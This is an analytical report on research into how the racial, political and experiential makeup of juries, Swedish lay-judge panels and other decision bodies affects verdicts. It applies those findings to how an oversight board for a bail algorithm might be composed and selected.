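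The experiment found no effect on verdicts, but it could have missed a modest one. About 83 percent of juries reached a verdict, so the comparison between all-white juries and those with two or more people of color uses only about 200 verdicts, and these varied a great deal. A rough calculation puts the margin of error at nine or ten points on a 100-point scale, which is as large as the biggest change in private opinions. Accounting for differences between the 15 cases would narrow the margin, but not necessarily enough to detect a modest effect. In *A Comment on "The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies"*, Kim, Yang and Kim (2024) reproduced the main results, but they used the same data, so the sample is no larger.

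Transcripts of the discussions help explain this lack of influence. Elder and colleagues studied 407 of the groups and found that people of color spoke less than white people and were less likely to mention the punishment they preferred. When a juror disagreed with the group, the others were more likely to take up that juror's preference in the discussion if the juror was white. The difference in speaking was no smaller on juries with two people of color than on juries with one. Too few juries had three or more to show whether a larger minority would have closed the gap.

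### Why one person mattered in Florida but not in Phoenix

The type of case may explain why one Black person in a pool of 27 could close a racial gap in convictions in Florida, while one or two people of color on a jury of six left verdicts unchanged in Phoenix. Jurors in Florida, like those in Texas and in Sommers's experiment, were often judging a Black defendant, whereas jurors in Phoenix were punishing companies. A white juror who worries about seeming prejudiced has a reason to reconsider a judgment about a Black defendant, but that worry gives them no reason to reconsider one about a company such as a railroad.

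People can also influence a verdict without winning an argument. In Michigan, white jurors changed their votes before the discussion began, and in Florida the lawyers may have used their challenges differently. Karpowitz and colleagues measured whether dissenting jurors could pull a verdict toward their own view, which is probably the hardest way for a small minority to affect it.

The type of decision matters as well. A juror can block a conviction without persuading anybody, at least until a retrial. A juror in Phoenix who wanted a higher award could also refuse to agree, but then the company faced no penalty, so accepting a number in the middle was usually better.

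These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has tested them against one another. The Florida and Phoenix studies differ in date and type of case, and the Florida study used real trials, while the Phoenix study used volunteers who knew that nobody would have to pay.

### What to expect from one minority member on a board

An oversight board that sets rules would usually be more like the Phoenix juries than the Florida ones. It discusses policy rather than one person's guilt, and if it votes by majority, no single member has a veto. On a five-member panel, one member's vote decides the outcome only when the other four are tied. A lone minority member would most likely shift colleagues' opinions a little but seldom change a decision.

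A small shift could still change the outcome of a close case. In Phoenix, jurors who had sat with one person of color differed from those who had sat with none by about 2 to 3 percent of the scale. On the bail survey's seven-point scale, that would be between 0.1 and 0.2 points, about as far as one experienced member had to move each colleague for the board of nine to forbid the use of juvenile misdemeanors. The comparison is loose, since one member among nine may have less influence than one among six, and the Phoenix result concerns race, not experience.

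But the board would have to turn its members' changed opinions into a changed decision, which the juries in Phoenix apparently failed to do. Although none of these experiments tested it, averaging private ratings after the discussion might work better than aiming for consensus, because members who had changed their minds wouldn't have to say so in front of the group.

Adding another minority member would probably help, though not in every way. In Phoenix, private opinions shifted more when there were two or more people of color, and Sommers found clear effects with two Black jurors. But a board that only adds a second minority member should not expect either of them to speak as much as their colleagues. A chair who asks each member for a view before open discussion might do more to get them speaking than adding another member would.

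Board members, unlike jurors, also work together for years. Political Science Now's *Diversity and Felony Convictions* describes the political scientist Harris's research on judges in Cook County, Illinois, who are closer to a board in this respect. *Can Racial Diversity among Judges Affect Sentencing Outcomes* treats diversity as a feature of the whole court, not of individual judges. As the court employed more Black judges, the gap between the sentences of white and Black defendants shrank. One explanation Harris offers is that white judges felt pressure to appear less prejudiced. Trial judges normally sentence alone, so this influence would not depend on a shared vote or on persuading colleagues in a meeting. A minority member of a board might affect colleagues in the same way over a three-year term, but Harris's finding is about a growing number of Black judges, not a single appointment.

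## Does the party of jurors change their verdicts?

Race is only a rough stand-in for politics, and research on American juries has paid little attention to party. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2015), in *Politics in the Courtroom*, point out that party does not appear in reviews covering more than 100 jury studies. They studied Swedish courts, where political parties nominate the lay judges, so researchers can identify each judge's party.

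In a Swedish criminal trial that could end in prison, three lay judges sit with one professional judge. Volunteers put themselves forward, the parties nominate them, and the local council appoints them for four years. Each party's share of the lay judges matches its share of council seats. This is proportional political weighting, much as a supporter of reserved seats might design it, but it applies to the pool and not to each panel of three. (It also balances little besides party. In 2010, 46 percent of lay judges were over 65, and only 16 percent were under 45.)

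Each of the four members has one vote, and the court convicts if at least three vote guilty. The three lay judges can therefore outvote the professional judge, and a two-to-two split means acquittal.

The Gothenburg District Court had almost 350 lay judges from nine parties in early 2013. The Social Democrats held 32 percent of the places and the Moderates, the main center-right party, 29 percent. Court staff give each lay judge about 15 dates for the coming year and put people with the same dates into groups of three, mixing the parties where they can. They then assign the groups to courtrooms in list order. The main exception is that they try to assign experienced people to murder and rape trials. Lay judges learn which case they will hear only when they arrive.

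Lawyers do not shape these panels the way they shape American juries, so researchers can compare seated panels directly instead of relying on the make-up of the pool. Anwar and colleagues also tested whether facts about the defendant or the case predicted who sat on the panel. Two of 40 tests were significant at the 5 percent level, the number expected by chance.

### Verdicts in Gothenburg

The study covers 956 cases of violent or threatening crime from 2009 to 2012, with 1,152 verdicts on individual defendants. Anwar and colleagues left out defendants who fully admitted guilt. Most panels had a Social Democrat, a Moderate or both, so the researchers focused on parties further from the center, mainly the far-left Left Party, which calls itself feminist, and the far-right Sweden Democrats, who oppose immigration.

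Across all cases, having a Sweden Democrat or Left Party member on the panel made no significant difference to the share of charges that ended in conviction. Differences appeared only when the researchers grouped cases by defendant or victim. A Sweden Democrat raised the conviction rate by 16 percentage points for defendants under 21 and by 17 points for defendants with Arabic names, but had no significant effect when the defendant's name was not Arabic. A Left Party member raised the rate by 14 points when there was a female victim, but had no significant effect when the victims were all male.

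The Left Party's feminism explains its result better than its position on a simple left-right scale, which would predict the opposite, that its lay judges convict less often. In a 2010 election survey, the party's supporters were 15 points less likely than Social Democrats to favor longer prison sentences. The bail survey measured politics on a single scale from very liberal to very conservative, and a board balanced on that scale could still be lopsided on the issue a particular case raises.

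The estimate for Arabic names is based on very few defendants, so the true effect could be well above or below 17 points. Sweden Democrats sat on 9 percent of panels and 22 percent of defendants had Arabic names, so only about 20 defendants in the main analysis would have had an Arabic name and a Sweden Democrat on the panel. About 100 would have had a female victim and a Left Party member on the panel. Both results held up after adjusting for the offense, the defendant's record, the judge and the prosecutor.

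The records also can't show which panels were right. A Left Party member may have been too ready to convict, or may have corrected other members' reluctance to believe women.

### Deciding votes and changed minds

A lay judge can affect a verdict by casting the deciding vote or by changing a colleague's vote. The court records dissents, but fewer than 2 percent of the lay judges in the study dissented, so it is hard to tell from the recorded votes who agreed from the start.

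Anwar and colleagues first looked for peer effects by comparing each lay judge's votes across panels. Illness, schedule changes and the 2010 election had produced 793 groups of three, so the same person often sat with different colleagues. In cases with a female victim, lay judges were 13 percentage points more likely to vote to convict on a charge when one of their colleagues came from the Left Party. The estimate for sitting with a Sweden Democrat when the defendant had an Arabic name was larger, at 28 points, but much less precise. Lay judges with three years' experience or less seemed to change their votes the most.

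Some of these changed votes would not have affected the verdict. If three members want to convict and the fourth privately disagrees but votes with them to avoid an awkward dissent, the verdict stays the same. Economists call this behavior dissent aversion. But if a panel is heading for a two-to-two split and a Left Party member persuades one colleague to convict, the verdict changes. Anwar and colleagues call this kind of real persuasion a sway effect.

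To separate the two, they simulated panels whose members could not influence one another. They estimated how likely each lay judge was to vote to convict, based on the judge's own characteristics and the facts of the case, and removed the estimated influence of colleagues. They then drew a random vote for each of the three lay judges from these probabilities. All three received the same random adjustment, because some cases are stronger or weaker than they appear in the records. They added the professional judge's actual vote, counted three guilty votes as a conviction, and repeated the simulation 500 times.

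In the simulation, lay judges could affect a verdict only through their own votes. Any extra effect in the real trials should therefore come from persuasion:

| Effect on the chance of at least one conviction | Left Party member, female victim | Sweden Democrat, defendant with an Arabic name |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials | 14.2 points | 23.0 points |
| Simulation without peer effects | 11.6 points | 21.7 points |
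| Share due to persuasion | 18% | Under 6% |

(The 23 points and the earlier 17 measure different things. The smaller figure is for the share of charges that ended in conviction.)

Dissent aversion also appeared to be common, since about 20 percent of simulated panels disagreed about the verdict, compared with 4 percent of real ones. To match the real rate, Anwar and colleagues changed 80 percent of the simulated split votes to unanimous ones and measured peer effects again.

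In this second simulation, nobody persuaded anybody, yet lay judges still appeared to follow their Left Party colleagues. In cases with a female victim, having such a colleague raised a lay judge's chance of voting to convict by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 14.3 in the real trials. Dissent aversion could explain up to 10.5 of those 14.3 points, leaving at least 3.8 points, or about a quarter of the effect, for persuasion. Across several types of case, Anwar and colleagues put persuasion's minimum share at a third. For the Sweden Democrats, they attributed almost none of the peer effect to persuasion.

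In the University of Gothenburg's *Lay judges' political affiliations affect verdicts in Swedish criminal cases*, Hjalmarsson therefore concluded that most of the effect on verdicts came from these members' own votes. This is plausible on a panel of four, but a little hard to reconcile with the size of the effect. A member's vote decides the verdict only when exactly two of the other three vote to convict. If those three decide independently, this happens at most 44 percent of the time (when each has a two-thirds chance of voting to convict). To raise convictions by 17 percentage points without influencing the other members, a Sweden Democrat would have to vote guilty at least 38 points more often than the person he or she replaced.

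So either 17 points is too high or persuasion mattered more than the simulation suggests. Persuasion could have mattered more because the simulation used the professional judge's real vote. If a lay judge had persuaded the professional judge, the simulation would have counted that as part of the lay judge's direct effect.

In the journal version, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2019) still conclude that some colleagues genuinely changed their minds. In a draft written between the two versions, they also reported at least one case where Left Party members seemed to harden the views of colleagues who disagreed with them. A board that adds a member with strong opinions could get either reaction.

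If jurors' votes caused the Swedish effects, those effects should be smaller in larger groups, because a single vote often decides the outcome among four people but rarely among 20. A single political appointment to a full board would therefore probably change fewer decisions than one to a Gothenburg panel.

### Asylum and elder-care appeals

Swedish migration courts also use three lay judges and a professional. Martén (2016), in *Essays on Politics, Law, and Economics*, studied a much larger sample of 6,759 asylum appeals that courts in Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö heard between 2011 and 2013. Lay judges served on dates set in advance and could not choose their cases. Of these appeals, 21 percent succeeded.

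Martén compared panels that included other parties with panels made up only of Social Democrats and Moderates. The approval rate was about four percentage points higher with a Left Party member or a Christian Democrat on the panel, about three points higher with a Green, and four to five points lower with a Sweden Democrat. Applicants with a Sweden Democrat on the panel were therefore about nine points less likely to succeed than those with a Left Party member, a large gap given that only about a fifth of appeals succeed.

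This order broadly follows the parties' views on accepting refugees. The subject of the case mattered here too, as Christian Democrats were considerably more likely to vote for approval when the file mentioned Christianity or religious conversion. In earlier surveys that Martén cites, 30 to 60 percent of lay judges said their party's ideology influenced their work in court.

The lay judges' age, gender and possible foreign background (which Martén inferred from their names) made no significant difference. Demographic traits mattered little in the bail survey too. Martén and two colleagues later studied the officials who make the first decision on asylum. They examined about 55,000 applications and found that officials' gender, experience, education and country of birth did not affect the outcome, according to Uppsala University's *Does it matter which Migration Agency official handles or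 decides an asylum case?* (2026). But these officials are not party nominees, and party was not among the traits listed, so the finding does not rule out an effect of their politics.

Persuasion may have played a larger part in the asylum appeals than in Gothenburg's criminal trials. In the migration courts the professional judge breaks ties, so the three lay judges can overrule the judge only if they all agree. If only votes mattered, one might expect the approval rate to jump when a third lay judge from a party favorable to immigration joined the panel, but it rose fairly steadily. Compared with panels that had no such lay judges, the rate was 1.6 points higher with one (not a significant difference), 5.3 points higher with two and 8.4 points higher with three. This only hints at persuasion, because members of other parties sometimes vote to approve too, and Martén could not separate persuasion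 from voting power. The lay judges did outvote the professional judge in 185 cases, almost always to approve an appeal that the judge wanted to reject.

Removing the lay judges would not make the decisions consistent. Among professional judges with at least 50 cases, those at the 75th percentile approved appeals about ten percentage points more often than those at the 25th, after Martén accounted for differences between cases. Some of that gap is luck, since chance alone would typically move the observed approval rate of a judge with 50 cases about six points from its true value. Even so, which professional judge hears an appeal may matter as much to the applicant as a lay judge's party.

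Elder-care appeals would be a useful further test because they involve public spending, on which left and right commonly disagree. Uppsala University's *Courts as guarantor for an individualized and need based eldercare?* explains that a court can grant someone a place in residential care that the municipality refused. Leijon and Moberg's *Mixed administrative courts* uses the random assignment of lay judges to examine whether party affects these decisions, but its abstract does not include the results. In a separate analysis, Leijon and Moberg found that approval rates vary between courts. Different professional judges or different appeals could explain that variation, so it is not evidence that party matters.

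The Swedish government has considered recruiting some lay judges from outside the parties. In 2025, the European Commission reported that the debate over protecting the independence of lay-judge nominations had not led to any changes. Anwar and colleagues note that recruiting outside the parties would reduce political bias only if the new lay judges decided cases differently from the old ones.

### Independents in North Carolina

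There is some evidence that people without a party judge differently, though it comes from America. Foresta (2025), in *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, studied North Carolina trials using day-to-day chance variation in who reported for jury duty. One additional independent in the jury pool lowered the conviction rate by 2.85 percentage points. An additional Democrat also seemed to lower it, but that effect was not statistically significant.

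This is a large effect for one person who might not sit on the jury. It is also unexpected if independents are assumed to fall between the two parties, since the biggest difference should then be between Democrats and Republicans. But some independents hold strong views that neither party represents, and others distrust institutions in general, which could make them slower to believe a prosecutor. Foresta's result is consistent with that explanation but does not test it.

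A board split evenly between Democrats and Republicans could therefore leave out independents, the group with the clearest effect on verdicts. Legal caps on how many commission seats one party may hold do not solve this, since they need not reserve seats for independents.

Foresta also found that Democrats were 3.7 percentage points more likely than others to be removed during jury selection. The difference for independents was not significant. Lawyers may have been removing people for their politics, but most Black voters in North Carolina are Democrats, so race could account for part of the difference. Removals could also hide some of the Democrats' influence, because people who are removed don't vote on the verdict. Foresta allowed for this by using the politics of the jury pool to estimate the effect of the seated jurors, and the results were similar.

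### A balanced pool with unbalanced panels

Proportional seats kept the Sweden Democrats' average influence in Gothenburg small. They sat on 9 percent of panels, so an effect of 17 points on those panels adds only about 1.5 points to the conviction rate of all defendants with Arabic names. But the whole effect fell on the roughly one in ten defendants whose panel included a Sweden Democrat. The balance of the pool did not cancel the bias of individual members, because a defendant's chances depended on which three people the court assigned.

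An oversight board that hears cases in panels would have the same problem. Suppose a 20-member board has seven liberals, seven moderates and six conservatives. It hears identical appeals from defendants who object that a bail algorithm counted their juvenile misdemeanors. All the liberals and four of the moderates would uphold such an appeal, and the other three moderates and all the conservatives would reject it. The full board would uphold every appeal by 11 votes to nine.

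If members vote their own views, smaller panels give these results:

| Who decides | Share of identical appeals rejected |
|---|---|
| All 20 members | 0% |
| Five members drawn at random | 40% |
| Three members drawn at random | 42% |
| One liberal, one moderate and one conservative | 43% |

The random panel of three could be any of 1,140 groups, and 480 of those include at least two members who would reject the appeal. Panels of five, the size Meta's board uses, are hardly more consistent.

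Balancing every panel does not help either, because the liberal and the conservative vote opposite ways and the moderate decides. Three of the seven moderates would reject the appeal, so the outcome depends on which moderate the board draws. Gothenburg's court staff tried to mix parties on each panel, and party still affected the verdicts.

Random panels disagree with the full board less often when the board is less divided. If the full board would uphold the appeals by 14 votes to six, random panels of three would reject 20 percent of them and random panels of five would reject 13 percent.

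Outsiders might not notice this. In the 11-to-nine example, 78 percent of random three-member panels would have members who disagreed. If the losing member usually went along with the other two, as many Swedish lay judges seem to do, most decisions would look unanimous. Two defendants with the same record could then get opposite answers from panels that both appeared to agree. A board could detect this by occasionally giving the same case to two panels and comparing the results.

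Having all 20 members decide together would treat identical appeals alike, which is a strong reason to have the full board set rules. It would not make the board impartial, because a prejudice shared by most members would affect every appeal, whereas some small panels would avoid it by chance. Full-board decisions also take more of everyone's time, so they may be impractical for individual cases.

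Meta's board compromises by letting a majority of all members send a panel's draft decision to a new panel. In the example, the 11 members who favor the appeals could keep sending back rejections until a panel upheld the appeals, which would match the full board's results. But this works only if members are willing to overturn their colleagues' drafts, and people who avoid dissenting on their own panel may be just as reluctant to challenge another panel's decision.

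## Does direct experience make a member biased or better informed?

Swedish parties nominate lay judges for their politics, and the courts accept this. American courts are much warier of people who have been through something like the case they would decide. Under a proposal to give former defendants seats on a bail board, such experience would be a qualification.

In the bail survey, people who had attended a bail hearing thought it less fair to count juvenile records than others did. This could reflect knowledge of how young people get such records or sympathy with defendants, so the survey can't show whether experience made them better informed or biased.

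The argument for excluding people with direct experience is that one bad experience can bias their view of unrelated cases. A man who spent three weeks in jail because he couldn't afford bail knows a lot about one decision, which may have been unusual. If he describes it in the jury room, the lawyers can't question him as they could a witness. He may also resent the officials who jailed him.

The counterargument is that people without the experience also fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, which nobody notices because the rest of the panel shares them. Someone who has never been arrested may think a missed court date shows contempt for the court, while a former defendant may know people who missed theirs because they couldn't get time off work. *Cops and Convicts* (2018), by the law professor James Binnall, quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning that excluding a group costs a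 jury "a perspective on human events that may have unsuspected importance."

### Whom the courts keep out

Maine is the only state that places no limits on jury service by people with felony convictions. Binnall (2025), in *Felon Juror Exclusion Rationales Don't Hold Up To Scrutiny*, counts 26 jurisdictions, including the federal courts, that ban them from juries for life and 13 that ban them until they complete their sentences. Most of the others have narrower limits, such as a waiting period or a ban only for certain offenses.

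Bans on jury service for people with felony convictions affect about 19 million people, or 8 percent of American adults and 23 percent of Black adults, so they change the racial makeup of juries. Binnall's *The Exclusion of Convicted Felons from Jury Service* cites sociologist Darren Wheelock's estimate that Georgia's ban lowers the expected number of Black men on a jury from 1.65 to 1.17.

Courts have given two reasons for barring people with felony convictions from juries. One is that a felony shows bad character, which would either impair a jury's work or damage its reputation. The other is that people with convictions would be biased. In 1979 the California Supreme Court accepted that such a person might resent the system and see the defendant as "a fellow underdog caught in its toils."

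Courts do not apply the second reason evenly. Police officers and crime victims may be biased too, but courts usually question them individually and remove only those who seem unable to be fair. In 2018 just 13 jurisdictions disqualified police officers, two of them only in criminal cases.

Prospective jurors can still lose their seats through individual questioning. Clair and Winter (2022) interviewed 103 judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers in one northeastern state for *The collateral consequences of criminal legal association during jury selection*. Most thought both suspected criminality and having been a crime victim could bias a juror in some cases.

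Several places have relaxed their bans on jurors with felony convictions. California restored jury eligibility in 2020 to most people who have finished their sentences, and Louisiana did so in 2021 for people five years past theirs. But Binnall found that three years after California's change, half its 58 counties either didn't mention the new law on their websites or described it misleadingly. A board that opened seats to former defendants would also have to make sure they heard about it.

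### Measuring the bias

Binnall (2014), in *A Field Study of the Presumptively Biased*, was the first to test whether people with felony convictions are as biased as courts assume. He gave a 12-question test to 242 of them, 245 other eligible jurors and 218 eligible jurors who were studying law. Scores run from 12 (most favorable to the defense) to 60 (most favorable to the prosecution), with a midpoint of 36.

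The people with convictions averaged 33.29 and leaned further toward the defense than eligible jurors in general, so the courts' suspicion has some basis. However, nearly a third of them were neutral or favored the prosecution. Their average also did not differ significantly from that of the law students, who are not barred from juries.

Binnall later gave the same test to 211 California police officers, who averaged 38.86, or 2.86 points above the midpoint. People with convictions averaged 2.71 points below it. Binnall calls the difference between these two distances statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.218 means it wasn't.

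The two groups overlap a good deal. If their scores follow bell curves with the averages and spreads that Binnall reported, a randomly chosen person with a conviction would favor the prosecution more than a randomly chosen officer about one time in four. A rule that admits every officer and bans everyone with a conviction is therefore a crude way to remove bias. (The officers were volunteers at training sessions, so they may not be typical.)

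In his 2025 article, Binnall writes that studies suggest people with felony convictions "do not hold pretrial biases." His own results contradict this and better support the weaker claim that these people lean toward the defense about as far as police officers lean toward the prosecution. Binnall is also an advocate on the issue and testified for California's reform.

This suggests filling a board's experience seats from more than one side. If a person with a conviction and a police officer each had their group's average score, the two would average 36.1, almost exactly the midpoint. A bail board that reserved seats only for former defendants would lack this balance.

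### Jurors with convictions in the jury room

A test score doesn't show how someone behaves in a discussion, so Binnall (2018), in *Jury diversity in the age of mass incarceration*, put 101 people from Southern California on 19 mock juries of four to seven members. Twenty-one of them had felony convictions and were on parole. Five juries had no parolees, eight had one and six had more than one. The juries watched a 94-minute re-enactment of a bank robbery trial in which the defendant was also on parole, and then deliberated.

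Jurors with criminal convictions participated more than other jurors. On average, each spoke for 24 percent of the jury's discussion, compared with 17 percent for other jurors, and was the first to raise 3.43 facts of the case, compared with 1.09. They led four of the 14 mixed juries, volunteering each time. Members of a minority therefore do not always go quiet, although jurors of color in Phoenix spoke less than white jurors.

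But the mixed juries as a whole did no better. They covered 8.3 facts on average, which was not significantly different from the 8.6 covered by juries without a convicted member. Binnall's averages imply that jurors with convictions raised about 62 percent of the facts on mixed juries, although they probably made up less than a third of the members. They seem to have raised facts that other jurors would otherwise have raised. The trial was simple, with only four witnesses, so jurors with a different perspective may have had little to add.

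The experiment is more useful as evidence against the fear that jurors with convictions would disrupt a discussion. Jurors were about equally satisfied with the discussion whether or not their jury included someone with a conviction, and jurors with and without convictions rated the witnesses about equally credible. But with only 19 juries, Binnall could have missed moderate differences, and he calls his findings merely suggestive. He also recruited one group at parole meetings and the other through courthouse notices, so the talkative jurors may have differed from the rest in other ways.

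### Police stops and police testimony

Experienced jurors had more to explain in a more complicated case. Lynch and Laguna (2024), in *Police talk in the jury room*, analyzed an experiment in which 822 people in the Los Angeles area formed 144 mock juries of four to seven members. They watched a trial based on a real federal case. A highway patrol officer had stopped a driver and found 120 grams of heroin. The defense did not dispute the drugs, but the charge was conspiracy, so prosecutors had to prove that the driver had agreed to sell them to an informant. The defendant was Black in some versions and white in others.

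Seventy-one percent of juries with at least one Black member acquitted, compared with 51 percent of juries with none. Juries that criticized the police testimony more often were also more likely to acquit. Juries made more than twice as many critical comments about the patrol officer when the defendant was Black. The researchers assigned the defendant's race at random but not the racial make-up of the juries, so other differences between the juries could explain part of the 20-point gap.

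Lynch and Laguna had recordings of 117 of the discussions, which show how jurors drew on their own experience. The officer had testified that the driver seemed nervous and had his license and registration ready, as if this were suspicious. On one jury, a Black woman responded that police had stopped her the other day. She had been frightened and had handed over her papers at once because she didn't want to be moving around during the stop. Another woman mentioned the risk of being shot. The last juror who favored conviction then changed her vote.

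This is a good example of experience providing information. The woman offered an innocent explanation for a particular fact rather than asking anyone to distrust the police in general, and her colleagues could judge whether the explanation was plausible.

Other jurors made broader claims. On a jury split three to three, a woman said the police and the FBI "frame people all day long," and another juror asked what evidence there was of that in this case. The argument seemed to harden both sides. The jurors agreed only after one of them read the judge's instructions aloud and the discussion turned to whether the informant was believable.

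Lynch and Laguna examined 50 discussions that moved toward acquittal and included criticism of the police testimony. Jurors speculated about police misconduct in only six of them, usually without persuading anyone. Ninety percent of juries that moved toward acquittal discussed the judge's instructions, compared with 68 percent of those that moved toward conviction, so it is unlikely that most acquittal-leaning juries were simply ignoring the law. But the 50 discussions were chosen because they moved toward acquittal, so they can't show how often a juror described a police stop and changed nobody's mind.

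In *Downstream Effects of Frayed Relations*, Lynch and Shaw (2023) had 649 Black and white eligible jurors judge a similar drug case with a Black defendant individually, without discussion. Black participants were less likely than white participants to convict, especially when the informant was white. They also found the FBI agent less credible and had more negative views of the police. A mediation analysis, which tests whether one difference between groups helps to account for another, linked the gap in verdicts to how legitimate participants thought the police were.

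The mediation result is only a correlation, since the researchers did not change anyone's opinion of the police. Opinions of the police also differ from direct experience, because people can form them from the news or relatives' stories. Black women accounted for most of the racial difference in verdicts, so race alone was a poor predictor of a participant's verdict. A board that wants members with experience of police stops should ask candidates about it instead of inferring it from their race.

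### Washington and California

In a real trial, a prosecutor might well have used a peremptory challenge to remove the woman who described her traffic stop. Washington Courts' *GR 37 Jury Selection* has made this harder since April 2018. Judges must now presume that a challenge is invalid if the lawyer's reason is that the juror has had contact with the police, distrusts them, or is close to someone they have arrested.

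The rule is meant to stop racial exclusion, because lawyers have often given these reasons when removing jurors of color. A judge can refuse to let a lawyer remove someone over a police stop without deciding that the stop makes that person a better juror, so the rule offers only limited support for experience seats.

California followed with *CA AB3070*, which has applied to criminal trials since January 2022. The legislature found that many routine reasons for removing jurors were associated with stereotypes. The law lists a negative experience with the police among the reasons presumed invalid. To overcome the presumption, a lawyer must show that the reason is unrelated to race or any other protected trait and that it affects the juror's ability to be fair.

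SDAP's *AB3070 Sumaries*, a digest of rulings under California's AB 3070, describes an appeal that succeeded because a lawyer had removed a juror over her bad experience with the police. A later bill, California Legislature's *CA AB3039*, would have taken views about the police off the law's list of presumptively invalid reasons for removing a juror. The California Supreme Court first interpreted the law in July 2026, but At the Lectern's *Supreme Court interprets Justice Liu-influenced statute to prevent discriminatory jury selection* (2026) explains that the ruling covered only reasons based on a juror's behavior, such as seeming inattentive.

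Courts can question potential jurors individually, as a Washington murder case shows. In *State of Washington v. Nigel Sinclair Hogan Sr*, decided in June 2026, the Washington Supreme Court described two potential jurors who had expressed strong doubts about the justice system. Juror 40, who was white, criticized how police treat "historically underrepresented groups" but promised to keep an open mind. Juror 25 said his brother had gone to prison for a crime he did not commit. When the prosecutor asked Juror 25 whether he should serve, he replied, "Honestly, no, ma'am."

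The prosecutor removed juror 40 with a peremptory challenge. The Supreme Court upheld the removal because the presumption is rebuttable and the prosecutor had kept other jurors with similar views, including jurors of color. Juror 25, who had told the defense that being fair would be difficult "but certainly possible," served after the trial judge refused to remove him for cause.

Oddly, the man who doubted his own fairness stayed, while the one who promised an open mind left. But lawyers on both sides could at least ask juror 25 whether his brother's case would keep him from being fair in this one, which a blanket ban would not allow.

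### Reserved seats on employment tribunals

British employment tribunals, which decide disputes between workers and employers such as claims of unfair dismissal or discrimination, have long appointed people for their experience. A full panel has a judge, a lay member with experience on the employer's side and another with experience on the employee's side. Each has one vote, so the two lay members can outvote the judge. The lay members are supposed to judge impartially and not represent the side they come from.

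*Williams v Compair Maxam* (1982) shows what members with direct experience can contribute. Managers had chosen which workers to dismiss largely by personal preference and without consulting the union. The appeal judge said he could contribute little on what was normal and proper practice in industry. The two lay members drew on their own experience to supply the standards, which included early warning, consultation with the union and objective criteria for choosing whom to dismiss. The appeal succeeded, and later tribunals used those standards.

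The lay members there helped set a rule, which is close to what a bail board would do. They also came from opposite sides of the workplace, so their agreement was harder to dismiss as bias than either one's opinion alone.

One well-known case doesn't show how often lay members make a difference. *The Role of Lay Members in Employment Rights Cases* (Corby and Latreille, 2011) surveyed judges and lay members and found that both groups generally valued the lay members' knowledge of workplaces, though the judges were less enthusiastic. Panel members have a reason to value their own contribution, however. Split decisions are rare, but as in Sweden, a unanimous decision can follow persuasion, reluctance to dissent, or both.

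The role of lay members in British employment tribunals has shrunk. Since 2012, judges have normally heard unfair dismissal claims alone. Full panels remained standard for discrimination claims until October 2024, when new rules let judges decide whether a case needs lay members. An oversight board's founders should therefore specify which decisions require a member with direct experience, or the chair may gradually stop including such members.

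### Outsiders on research ethics boards

American institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, have weaker requirements. Federal rules require at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one who has no other connection with the institution. The same person can fill both roles. The board can't approve a study at a full meeting unless a non-scientist is present, but the outside member doesn't have to be there.

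Neither requirement guarantees that anyone on the board has been a research subject. A retired lawyer could satisfy both. These seats are meant to add perspectives from outside science and the institution, so their record is only indirect evidence about the effects of direct experience.

Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards*, studied meetings at American medical centers and found that community members played a smaller part in the discussions than other members did. A lone outsider among scientists has to follow technical documents as well as speak up, and a former defendant on a board of statisticians would have the same difficulty.

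The rules for research on prisoners come much closer to reserving a seat for someone with direct experience. A board reviewing such research must include a prisoner or a suitably qualified prisoners' representative. Apart from any prisoner members, most of the board must have no association with the prison involved. The rules bring in someone who knows prison life while limiting the influence of people with ties to that prison.

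### Separating a stake from experience

A member has a stake in a decision if it could affect that member, a close relative or an employer. Past experience of a similar decision is not a stake. A former defendant whose case ended ten years ago gains nothing when a board bars a bail algorithm from using juvenile misdemeanors, but someone awaiting a bail hearing under that algorithm might be released as a result.

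The distinction gives workable answers for a bail board:

| Possible member | Stake in this decision? | Take part and vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Former defendant whose case is closed | No | Yes |
| Defendant whose bail hearing will use the algorithm | Yes | No |
| Crime victim, when an unrelated defendant appeals | No | Yes |
| Crime victim, when the accused attacker appeals | Yes | No |
| Police officer who did not work on the case | No | Yes |
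| Employee of the company that sells the algorithm | Yes | No |

Whether direct experience biases a member depends on the decision as well as the person, so a stake in one decision is usually a reason to sit out that decision rather than leave the board. The board can still use the member's knowledge. On institutional review boards, a member with a conflicting interest cannot help review the study but may provide information the board requests. Similarly, the defendant awaiting a hearing could answer questions about the bail process and leave before the discussion and vote.

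A member with no stake in a decision can still be closed-minded. Juror 25 had nothing to gain from the verdict in the murder trial, but his brother's imprisonment might have decided his vote. A board could ask every candidate to describe a case in which they would decide against the side they sympathize with. A former defendant who can't imagine keeping anyone in jail before trial would be a poor choice for a board that reviews bail decisions, as would a retired prosecutor who can't imagine releasing anyone.

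## Who controls the selection?

Screening questions give power to whoever judges the answers. A company that wanted no former defendants on its board could reject every one of them as closed-minded. American courts have long faced this problem because they allow peremptory challenges, which let two sides that both want to win remove potential jurors without giving a reason.

### How strikes shape a jury

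Suppose ten people are in the pool for a jury of six, and each side may remove, or strike, two of them. Both lawyers have the same estimates of how likely each person is to vote to convict: 10, 30, 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 80 and 95 percent.

The prosecutor strikes the people at 10 and 30 percent, and the defense lawyer strikes those at 80 and 95. The six who remain range from 40 to 70 percent. Their average is 57 percent, almost the same as the pool's 56, but both extremes are gone. This is the usual argument for peremptory challenges, which let each side remove the people it fears most without proving that they are biased.

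If someone at 60 percent replaces the person at 10 percent, the prosecutor can use the spare strike on the person at 40 percent, and the jury's average rises to 60. If jurors vote independently, the chance that all six vote to convict on the first ballot is 4.5 percent, compared with 3 percent for the original jury. The person at 10 percent therefore made a conviction less likely without sitting on the jury, because the prosecutor used a strike on her that would otherwise have removed the person at 40. This may partly explain why a single Black member of the jury pool mattered so much in the Florida trials that Anwar and colleagues studied.

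Strikes are hardest on small groups. If the people at 10 and 30 percent were the only two Black members of the pool, the prosecutor's two strikes would leave none on the jury. The defense could do nothing about it, because a lawyer can remove people but can't add them.

It also matters whether lawyers see the whole pool before striking anyone. In the example, they could compare all ten people first. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (2021) models this procedure and another in which people come forward one at a time. Under the second, an extreme person can get on the jury if she comes forward after both sides have used all their strikes. A lawyer with few strikes left may also accept a moderately hostile juror to save them for someone worse.

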